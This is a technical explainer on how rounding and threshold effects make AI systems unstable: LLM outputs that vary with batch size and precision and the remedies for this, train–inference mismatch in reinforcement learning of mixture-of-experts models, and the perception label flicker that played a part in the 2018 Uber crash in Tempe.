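### Accuracy in 12 hardware and batch settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). One of their tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

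| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three questions. The full range of scores is wider than the standard deviation. In the six settings that used the A100, one of the two GPU types, the first model solved between 11 and 16 questions in BF16, or 37 to 53%. In FP32 it solved 13 every time, so the score was repeatable but no higher than the BF16 average of 13.7.

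The other two models seem much more stable, but they solved only about 11% and 4% of the problems in separate tests with random sampling, so they had few correct answers to lose.

The effect is harder to see in accuracy scores on larger tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the first model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though its text differed between settings on 99.6% of the problems. Many of those differences didn't change the final answer, and others cancelled out in the score. Du and colleagues saw this cancellation when they ran a small Qwen model on 100 problems in two formats. The model solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine problems only in BF16 and ten only in FP16.

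Thinking Machines quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues' paper as an example of the incomplete explanation based on concurrency. This doesn't weaken the paper's measurements, since Yuan and colleagues deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. But despite the zeros in the table for FP32, the first model's text still differed between settings for 24% of the problems in a set of hard programming problems.

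### What the remedies guarantee and cost

Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 makes the rounding errors much smaller, so fewer of them can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Yuan and colleagues report that full FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. On AIME'24, LayerCast gave the same score as FP32 in all six A100 settings, and on MATH500 the text differed between settings for fewer than 3.4% of the problems. Both methods make reversals rare but can't eliminate them, because FP32 also rounds.

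Batch-invariant kernels instead keep the rounding errors but make them the same every time. They add the numbers for a given token in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored entries into four parts of 250, then use a different number of parts when the server is busier. A batch-invariant kernel could use parts of 256 every time, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

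This guarantee slows generation. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts with a smaller model in 26 seconds using standard kernels and in 42 seconds using its improved batch-invariant ones. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and found that its deterministic mode processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second. The whole batch also has to use the slower kernels if one request in it needs a repeatable answer. The server produced 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they accept that better kernels might reduce the slowdown.

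Verified speculation generates tokens with the fast standard kernels and checks them afterwards. Suppose the server has one confirmed token and generates three more. It then runs the model again on all four tokens at once. This checking pass always has the same size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If its results match the three new tokens, the server accepts them, along with a fourth from the checking pass. If the second new token doesn't match, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checking pass's token, and discards the third. It also replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the checking pass, since rounding differences in them could affect later tokens.

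The checking pass gives the same result in every run, though it is no more accurate than the fast one. In eight workloads where every request needed determinism, the server recomputed between 0 and 10.97% of the tokens. Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In one test, the server recomputed 6.81% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.41% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. When one request in 11 needed determinism, their server produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than without determinism. They tested the method on a single model with 8 billion weights.

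Du and colleagues address a different problem, in which one server runs a model in BF16 and another runs it in FP16. When the two leading scores are less than 0.001 apart, which happens at about 1% of steps, their method recalculates the final layer's scores in FP32. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised the number of identical outputs from 41 to 63 and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating at every step produced only 60 identical outputs and took about 2.5 times as long. It changed the scores at steps where the two formats had already matched, which created new differences. The selective method gave no benefit with batches of eight or more requests, and it doesn't guarantee identical outputs at any batch size.

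| Remedy | Guarantee | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | None, but differences become rare | Twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | None, but nearly as stable as FP32 | 34% less memory than FP32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Identical output at any batch size | 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second in SGLang |
| Verified speculation | Identical output for the requests that need it | Up to 10.97% of tokens recomputed, plus the checking |
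| Selective FP32 recalculation | None, but BF16 and FP16 agree more often | Less than 4% more time, with small batches only |

The two guarantees apply to a fixed model on fixed hardware and software. A different type of GPU may add numbers in a different order, so FP32 may be more useful for reproducing a published score on different machines, even though it comes with no guarantee.

### Is determinism desirable?

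Developers want repeatable outputs so that they can find bugs, compare versions of a program and audit past decisions. Some training methods work better when two programs compute exactly the same probabilities. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) accept that determinism is valuable for debugging, testing and some audits, but argue against making it the default. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and returning the same one every time hides the rest. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous reply to some request, a greedy run may never produce one, but 500 random samples have a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

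In FP32, one of the reasoning models Yuan and colleagues tested scored 43.3% on AIME'24 with greedy decoding in every A100 setting, but averaged about 54% over 64 runs with random sampling. The gap on MATH500 was smaller, at about 87% with greedy decoding and 91% with sampling. A perfectly repeatable score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model performs in normal use.

But this objection applies to greedy decoding, which deterministic arithmetic doesn't require. Gond and colleagues describe a sampling method in SGLang that computes its random numbers from a seed, a starting number the user can choose. The same prompt and seed always give the same answer, while different seeds can give different ones. A developer can use 1,000 seeds to see how the model's answers vary, then reproduce any answer that looks dangerous. Determinism does make a successful attack reliably repeatable,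 as Joshi and colleagues worry, but it also helps the developer fix the weakness.

Rounding differences are also a poor substitute for random sampling. The split of 992 to 8 in the Feynman experiment depended on how the server grouped its requests, so it doesn't measure the probability the model assigned to each continuation. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that variation should reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise". They prefer a stable distribution of answers, or at least a stable meaning, to identical text. Deterministic arithmetic with seeded sampling makes that distribution easier to measure, so the main remaining objection is the extra computation. This is a good reason to let users request determinism only when they need it, as verified speculation does.

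### Repeatable answers can still be fragile

A deterministic system can still be sensitive to small changes in its input, and none of the five remedies prevents that. A server with batch-invariant kernels would give the same answer to all 1,000 copies of the Feynman prompt, but adding a full stop to the prompt could produce a different answer, which the server would also repeat every time. Likewise, the image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon would make the same mistake on every run.

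Joshi and colleagues report that models that seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when those prompts were reworded or reordered. More precise arithmetic wouldn't prevent this, because rewording a prompt can change the token scores by much more than rounding does. It can even put a different token in first place when the original leader had a large margin.

Deterministic arithmetic makes fragility easier to measure, because any difference between two answers must then come from the change to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues lacked that certainty, so they could give only an upper limit for the effect of their altered prompts.

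## A training run destabilised by rounding differences between two programs

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. A checker scores each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem, and training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually split this work between two programs. A generator writes the answers one token at a time, and a trainer processes the finished answers and computes the change to the weights. The generator then receives the new weights and writes the next batch.

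Both programs hold the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences can destabilise training even if every token stays the same, because the trainer uses the probabilities themselves. In the previous case, rounding caused trouble only when it changed which token ranked first.

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model produces its possible answers. Let μ(y) be the probability that the generator gives to an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the trainer gives to it. The intended update is

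average over answers y drawn from π of: R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

R(y) is the reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the change to the weights that makes y more likely. But the answers come from the generator's policy μ rather than the trainer's policy π, so any answer that μ produces more often than π would also counts too often in the average. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out a second problem. Training tunes the weights to suit the trainer, but users receive answers from a program like the generator.

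### How the differences add up over an answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio between the two programs is a product too:

π(y) / μ(y) = [π(y₁) / μ(y₁)] × [π(y₂) / μ(y₂)] × … × [π(yₙ) / μ(yₙ)]

Each factor compares the probabilities of one token, given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose an answer has 10,000 tokens, and the programs differ by 0.001 in the log probability of each token, which is a difference of about 0.1% in its probability. If the signs are random, most of the differences cancel, and the typical total is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1. If all the signs are the same, the total is 10, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. The aligned changes that fool an image classifier add up in the same way.

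In real answers, both signs occur, but one is more common than the other. The generator tends to pick tokens to which it assigns high probability, so tokens that it gives more probability than the trainer does appear more often than the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log μ − log π over generated tokens, measures this imbalance and is zero only if the two programs agree completely.

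Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, estimated the divergence between two widely used programs, SGLang as the generator and Megatron as the trainer. With Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights, it was 0.00064 per token. Over 10,000 tokens that would add up to 6.4, making an average answer about 600 times less probable under the trainer than under the generator.

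### Tokens sent to a different expert

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain several subnetworks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. This saves computation but introduces a threshold inside the network.

Suppose a router selects two of three experts. In the generator, experts A, B and C score 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, so the token goes to A and B. In the trainer, rounding swaps the last two scores, so the token goes to A and C. The layer weights the chosen experts' outputs in proportion to e raised to the power of their scores, so A makes up about 73% of the mix and the other expert 27%. Changing two scores by 0.001 each has therefore replaced more than a quarter of the mix. The routers in later layers then receive different input and may also choose different experts.

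Routers often choose different experts in the two programs. Ma and colleagues had the generator answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, and then passed the answers through the trainer. About 10% of the routers chose differently. The choice differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six layers per token on average. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, more than twice that of the ordinary model. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were roughly ten times as common as in the ordinary model.

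Ma and colleagues' remedy is routing replay, in which the generator records which experts it used for each token and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes the mixing proportions from its own scores, so training continues to adjust the router. In the example, the trainer would send the token to A and B and mix their outputs according to its own scores of 2.000 and 1.000. Without replay, the update would adjust expert C, which the generator did not use to write the answer.

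Replay changes only the choice of experts, and it reduced the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075. This suggests that routing flips caused about half of the mismatch in this model and ordinary rounding differences caused the rest.

The next table shows the results when Ma and colleagues trained the model for up to 180 steps. The score is the average over four mathematics tests. "Truncated weights" are a correction that limits the influence of tokens on which the programs disagree.

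| Starting model | Method | Training collapsed | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | No correction | Step 60 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Truncated weights | Step 105 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Routing replay | No | 71.8 |
| Base | No correction | Step 105 | 61.7 |
| Base | Truncated weights | No | 69.2 |
| Base | Routing replay | No | 70.7 |

Each score is the highest that a single run reached on the tests, so small differences may be luck. The collapses are stronger evidence, because they recurred in other settings. On software engineering tasks, training collapsed after about 90 steps without replay but stayed stable with it. Recording and replaying the choices slowed training by 3.45%.

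### Training in FP16

Qi and colleagues attribute the rounding differences to the low precision of BF16, the format most developers use to train language models. In a small reasoning model, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

To test whether this affected training, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that the model already solved in 20 to 80% of attempts. A sound training method should therefore bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. With BF16, the standard algorithm GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, even a basic algorithm reached 99%.

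The model had scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32 before training, so FP16 is unlikely to have helped by producing better answers. Keeping the trainer in BF16 but running the generator in FP32 also prevented the collapse, which is further evidence that FP16 helped by bringing the two programs into closer agreement. However, generation took nearly three times as long in FP32.

FP16's weakness is its narrow range. The largest number it can store is about 65,500, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16, and very small gradients can round to zero. Loss scaling solves the rounding problem by multiplying the loss by a large factor before the trainer computes the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. It doesn't stop values inside the model from exceeding the upper limit.

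Qi and colleagues, whose largest models had 14 and 30 billion weights, warned that much larger ones might overflow, though they expected engineers to solve this. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) then reported "severe overflow" with FP16 in extremely large models. The team was training a mixture-of-experts model with roughly hundreds of billions of weights, and chose routing replay instead. This reduced the difference in log probability from the order of 0.001 to the order of 0.0001.

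A compromise is to keep BF16 and use FP32 only where rounding does the most damage. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights. Both programs used FP32 for the same operations, including the router's probabilities and the final token scores. After comparing this with FP16, they kept BF16 because of its wider range.

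Some developers accept a larger mismatch for faster generation. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran most of the generator's layers with 8-bit numbers, which made generation 10 to 20% faster for an ordinary model and 30 to 50% faster for a mixture-of-experts model. The mismatch was largest when the router also used 8 bits. Leaving the router in BF16 brought the mismatch close to that of a generator running entirely in BF16, and raising the router to FP32 gave little further improvement. This fits the earlier account, in which a router turns small errors into large ones.

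### Why the same mismatch ruins some runs and not others

*Relax*, by Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026), describes a training system of that name and weakens the case for these remedies. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with SGLang and Megatron, the same model and programs with which Ma and colleagues had seen collapses. Replay reduced the mismatch by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without it. On a smaller, ordinary model, FP16 cut the average difference in log probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The reward rose sooner but ended at nearly the same level.

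Washbourne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, calling replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping training stable. Two features of their system may explain this. ZAYA1-8B sends each token to only one expert per layer, so a flip replaces the whole expert output rather than a quarter of it. The trainer also updates the weights while the generator is still writing, so part of an answer may come from an older version of the model. This existing mismatch leaves training less able to tolerate a second one from rounding differences.

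The mismatch biases each update, and the updated model produces the next answers. Whether a run fails therefore depends not only on the size of the mismatch but also on whether later updates correct the bias or add to it. Qi and colleagues observed that the mismatch grew before every collapse, until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave the same tokens a probability near 0. They suspect that the training algorithm causes this growth but have not confirmed it.

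Even when replay isn't essential, it can be a useful precaution that adds little time. It added 1.9% to the time per step in Relax, but 32% in veRL, another training system, because of the way veRL moved the routing records between the programs.

### Correcting the update with importance weights

Another approach leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it in the update. The trainer multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, w = π(y) / μ(y), so answers that the generator produces too often count for less and those it produces too rarely count for more. On average this gives exactly the intended update, because drawing y with probability μ(y) and multiplying by π(y) / μ(y) leaves π(y).

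The weights can make updates vary widely from one batch to the next. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The generator writes the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the trainer gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the second answer gets a weight of 10. In a batch of 100 answers, it appears once on average, which makes its average contribution correct, but about 37% of batches don't contain it and others contain it two or three times. With long answers, the weight is a product over thousands of tokens and can be far larger than 10, so a single answer may dominate an update.

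Truncation limits this by replacing any weight above a cap C with C. Masking drops any answer whose weight exceeds the cap. With a cap of 2, truncation gives the rare answer an average influence of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 instead of the correct 0.10, and masking gives it none. Both methods reduce the variance but introduce a bias against answers that the generator writes too rarely.

Trainers can also weight each token separately, which avoids the long product. But a token's weight corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely the generator was to write the text before it, so some bias remains even without a cap. In the BF16 test with 1,460 problems, truncated token-level weights only delayed the collapse. Masked weights for whole answers prevented it, but learning was slow and peaked at 95%. These corrections also needed an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate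 adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

Truncation worked better in the 8-bit experiments. Qiu and colleagues capped token weights at 2 and matched the accuracy of BF16 generation on an ordinary model. Accuracy fell noticeably without the weights.

### The September 2026 reassessment

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed cap removes the wrong weights. They express the disagreement about a token as a difference ε in log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If p is the trainer's probability for the token, its weight is exactly

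w = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

When ε = 1, the weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.72, or about 2.55, if p is 0.1, but only about 1.02 if p is 0.99. A cap of 2 would shrink the first weight and leave the second unchanged, although the difference in log odds between the two programs is the same in both cases. A fixed cap therefore mainly affects tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. In Yu and colleagues' measurements, the distribution of ε hardly depended on p, so there was no reason to treat those tokens as more suspect.

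They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), which limits e^ε to 1 + λ whatever the token's probability. With their λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 when p is 0.1 and 1.023 when p is 0.99, so both weights in the example are within their caps. A minimum value for 1 − p stops the cap from cutting off ordinary rounding errors on near-certain tokens.

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics tests over three runs.

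| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated token weights, cap 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masked token weights | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Masked weights for whole answers | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Cap that depends on p | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

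The new cap had the highest average each time, but it led masked token weights by less than one point. Three runs are too few to be confident in a gap that small. The comparison did not include routing replay. FP16 scored at most 0.3 points higher than training with no correction, a far smaller gain than in Qi and colleagues' tests. The uncorrected runs here still improved on the starting models, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent.

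A badly chosen correction did much more harm than no correction. On the first model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, well below the 28.9% before training. Capping large weights and also raising very small ones reduced it to 6.0%. Nearly all the variance came from weights above 1, so raising the small ones added bias with almost no benefit.

### Watching for a growing mismatch

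Engineers monitor the mismatch by comparing the log probabilities that the two programs give to the same generated tokens, usually summarising the difference as a KL divergence. Washbourne and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.00013 on answers to 128 prompts when using replay and their FP32 operations. They consider agreement at about this level necessary for stable training in their system.

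Because an average can hide a few severe disagreements, Ma and colleagues also track the share of tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. This share rose above 10% in the run that collapsed at step 60 but stayed below 0.01% in runs with replay.

A rising mismatch is a warning sign, but it does not reliably predict collapse. The mismatch rose before the collapses that Qi and colleagues saw, but it also rose throughout Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts runs, with both 8-bit and BF16 generation, while accuracy kept improving. Qiu and colleagues suggest using masked weights or routing replay if the instability becomes more severe.

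Some damage can be detected in the text but not in the probabilities. Washbourne and colleagues compress each stretch of an answer. If any stretch shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the model is probably repeating itself, and the system sets the reward for that answer to zero even if the final result is correct. They also count rare tokens, because their share often rises before other signs of failure appear.

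## A self-driving car that kept reclassifying a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

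The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. A perception component combined the sensor data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A path predictor used the label to estimate where the object would go, and a planner adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid it. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

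Like the expert routers in the previous case, the car's perception component turned scores into a single choice that later calculations depended on. It made this choice repeatedly as the car approached the pedestrian, and the result kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Planner or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No reaction |
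| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary, outside the car's path | No reaction |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | No reaction |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | No reaction |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | No reaction |
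| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

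The car slowed somewhat before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because it had detected Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. In its preliminary findings, which Fortune (2018) reported that May, the NTSB had put the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact instead of 1.2.

### How each new label erased her movement

The path predictor combined an object's previous positions with a goal typical of its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the predictor treated it as stationary, and the planner ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the predictor discarded the earlier positions.

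Suppose someone is 6 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, and the car will arrive in 4 seconds. A predictor that has the person's earlier positions can calculate that they will cover 1.5 × 4 = 6 metres and reach the car's path just as the car does. After a reset, the predictor has only one position and can't calculate a speed. If it treats the person as stationary, it predicts a gap of 6 metres and no collision.

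The software had other faults besides the unstable label. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and once the predictor had a second position, it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane. A wrong label can therefore cause a wrong prediction even when it is stable. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. But it could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian, so a stable and correct label might have been enough to predict Herzberg's path.

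At 1.5 seconds before impact, the predictor treated Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane, and the planner set a path to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this path steered the car towards where she was heading. The planner detected the emergency 0.3 seconds later from her position at that moment, but it had never predicted that she would walk there.

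This late recognition made the necessary braking much harder. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so a deceleration of 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The recorded speeds imply that at 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away and would have needed to decelerate at about 8.5 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

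### The one-second delay before braking

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or required the braking to increase by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

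If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

In Tempe, the delay used up 1.0 of the remaining 1.2 seconds, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Without the delay, the software would have sounded the alarm a second earlier but still not braked hard, because it already needed more braking than its limits allowed. Even if Uber had also removed the rule against braking to soften an impact, the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have mattered, since braking that increases by 5 m/s² per second takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph.

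### The causes the Board named

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

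The Board also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The division rarely checked recordings from the cameras facing its operators, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

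The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

The NTSB addressed the unstable labels in a separate finding rather than in its statement of probable cause. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators trained for people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company could have anticipated the danger. The NTSB reasoned that software under development will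 make mistakes, so a company testing it on public roads needs other safeguards to catch them. The unstable labels help explain why the software reacted late, but nothing else stopped the car because of failures by the operator and the company.

### Keeping the history when the label changes

After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to use all of an object's earlier positions even if its label changes. It also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. Keeping the positions causes no delay, because the software has already measured them, but it makes tracking mistakes last longer. If a person steps out from behind a parked van and the tracker treats both as one object, the van's positions may make the person seem to be standing still.

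The predictor also needs a model of movement that works for more than one kind of object. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple one that allows movement in any direction, because a model designed for cars would rule out some of the ways people walk. The disadvantage is that it also allows a car to slide sideways.

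Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash with software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

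This result supports the changes as a group but can't show how much each one helped. Because the new software labelled Herzberg correctly, the replay didn't test whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough if her label had kept changing. Uber also ran the replay itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about.

### Smoothing labels over time

Temporal smoothing bases each label on several recent camera or lidar frames instead of one. A simple version takes the most common label from the last five frames. One wrong frame has no effect, but a correct new label must appear in three frames before the system adopts it. At ten frames per second, this takes about 0.2 seconds longer than accepting the first new frame, and a car at 45 mph travels 4 metres in that time.

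Ivanovic and colleagues tested such a vote on driving data from the company Lyft, in which 2.1% of road users changed label while the car was observing them. A half-second vote corrected only 1 to 3% of these changes, because most of the wrong labels lasted too long. The same problem would have arisen in Tempe, where "other" and "bicycle" each persisted for about a second at a time. A short vote might have removed some of the rapid alternation in between, but it could not have produced the correct label, because "pedestrian" was never one of the labels.

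More recent systems combine past and present sensor data before they produce an output. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) compares networks that predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied. In one scene, a network that used one frame at a time lost a partly hidden pedestrian in two frames, another that used past frames lost the pedestrian in one, and the paper's proposed method did not lose the pedestrian in any. The scene was chosen to illustrate the method, so it shows that past frames can help but not how often they do.

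Unstable perception can also affect a planner when no object's label changes. Some cars use their sensors to map lanes and road edges as they drive. In one example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), the predicted road edge beside the vehicle ahead flickered, and the planner steered right to overtake through an apparent gap. In another, a lane divider disappeared and the planner could not determine whether to change lanes. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) warns that jittery outputs from frame-by-frame processing can spread to later components and make a vehicle behave erratically.

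### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state

A system with one threshold can switch back and forth when a score stays close to the threshold. Suppose a car treats an object as a hazard whenever its score is at least 0.5, and four successive frames give scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.49. The object's status changes three times. If the car instead uses what engineers call hysteresis, starting to treat an object as a hazard at 0.5 and stopping only when the score falls below 0.3, the status stays the same throughout.

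In this example, the car reacts to a new hazard as quickly as before, but false alarms last longer because the score has to fall further before they end. Raising the entry threshold reduces false alarms but slows the car's reaction. If a score rises by 0.05 per frame at ten frames per second, moving the entry threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 delays the reaction by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels 8 metres.

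For labels, the equivalent rule is to keep the current label until another label's score exceeds its score by a set amount. This reduces switching but can preserve a mistake. The system first labelled Herzberg a "vehicle", and such a rule could have kept that label in place for longer. The published timeline gives the labels but not their scores, so we can't tell whether the rule would have helped.

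### Passing on probabilities instead of one label

Another option is to give the predictor the probability of every label. If the probabilities for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian change from 40%, 39% and 21% to 39%, 40% and 21%, the top label changes but the numbers hardly do. Without a threshold between perception and prediction, a small change in perception need not cause a large change in the predictor's input. The predictor also receives the 21% probability of a pedestrian, which would be lost if only the top label were passed on.

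Ivanovic and colleagues built HAICU, a predictor that works this way, by modifying an existing program called Trajectron++. When Trajectron++ received the label "pedestrian" for a car, its predictions became much less certain, which could suddenly change the planned route. HAICU receives the probabilities along with each object's position and speed. Its developers report no loss of overall accuracy and no added computational complexity.

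*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared the two programs on traffic recordings from Tokyo that include label probabilities. It measured each program's error as the average distance between an object's real path and the closest of five predicted paths. Over 3 seconds, the error was 0.63 metres for HAICU and 0.72 metres for Trajectron++. Over 8 seconds, the errors were 5.00 and 5.62 metres, a small difference compared with the statistical uncertainty. Assuming that everything would keep moving at its current velocity gave an error of 5.17 metres.

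They also connected both predictors to the same planner and tested them in simulated driving, where each decision affects what the car encounters next. HAICU handled complex situations better. But the data for this test contained no label probabilities, so the result is weak evidence that passing them to the predictor improves driving.

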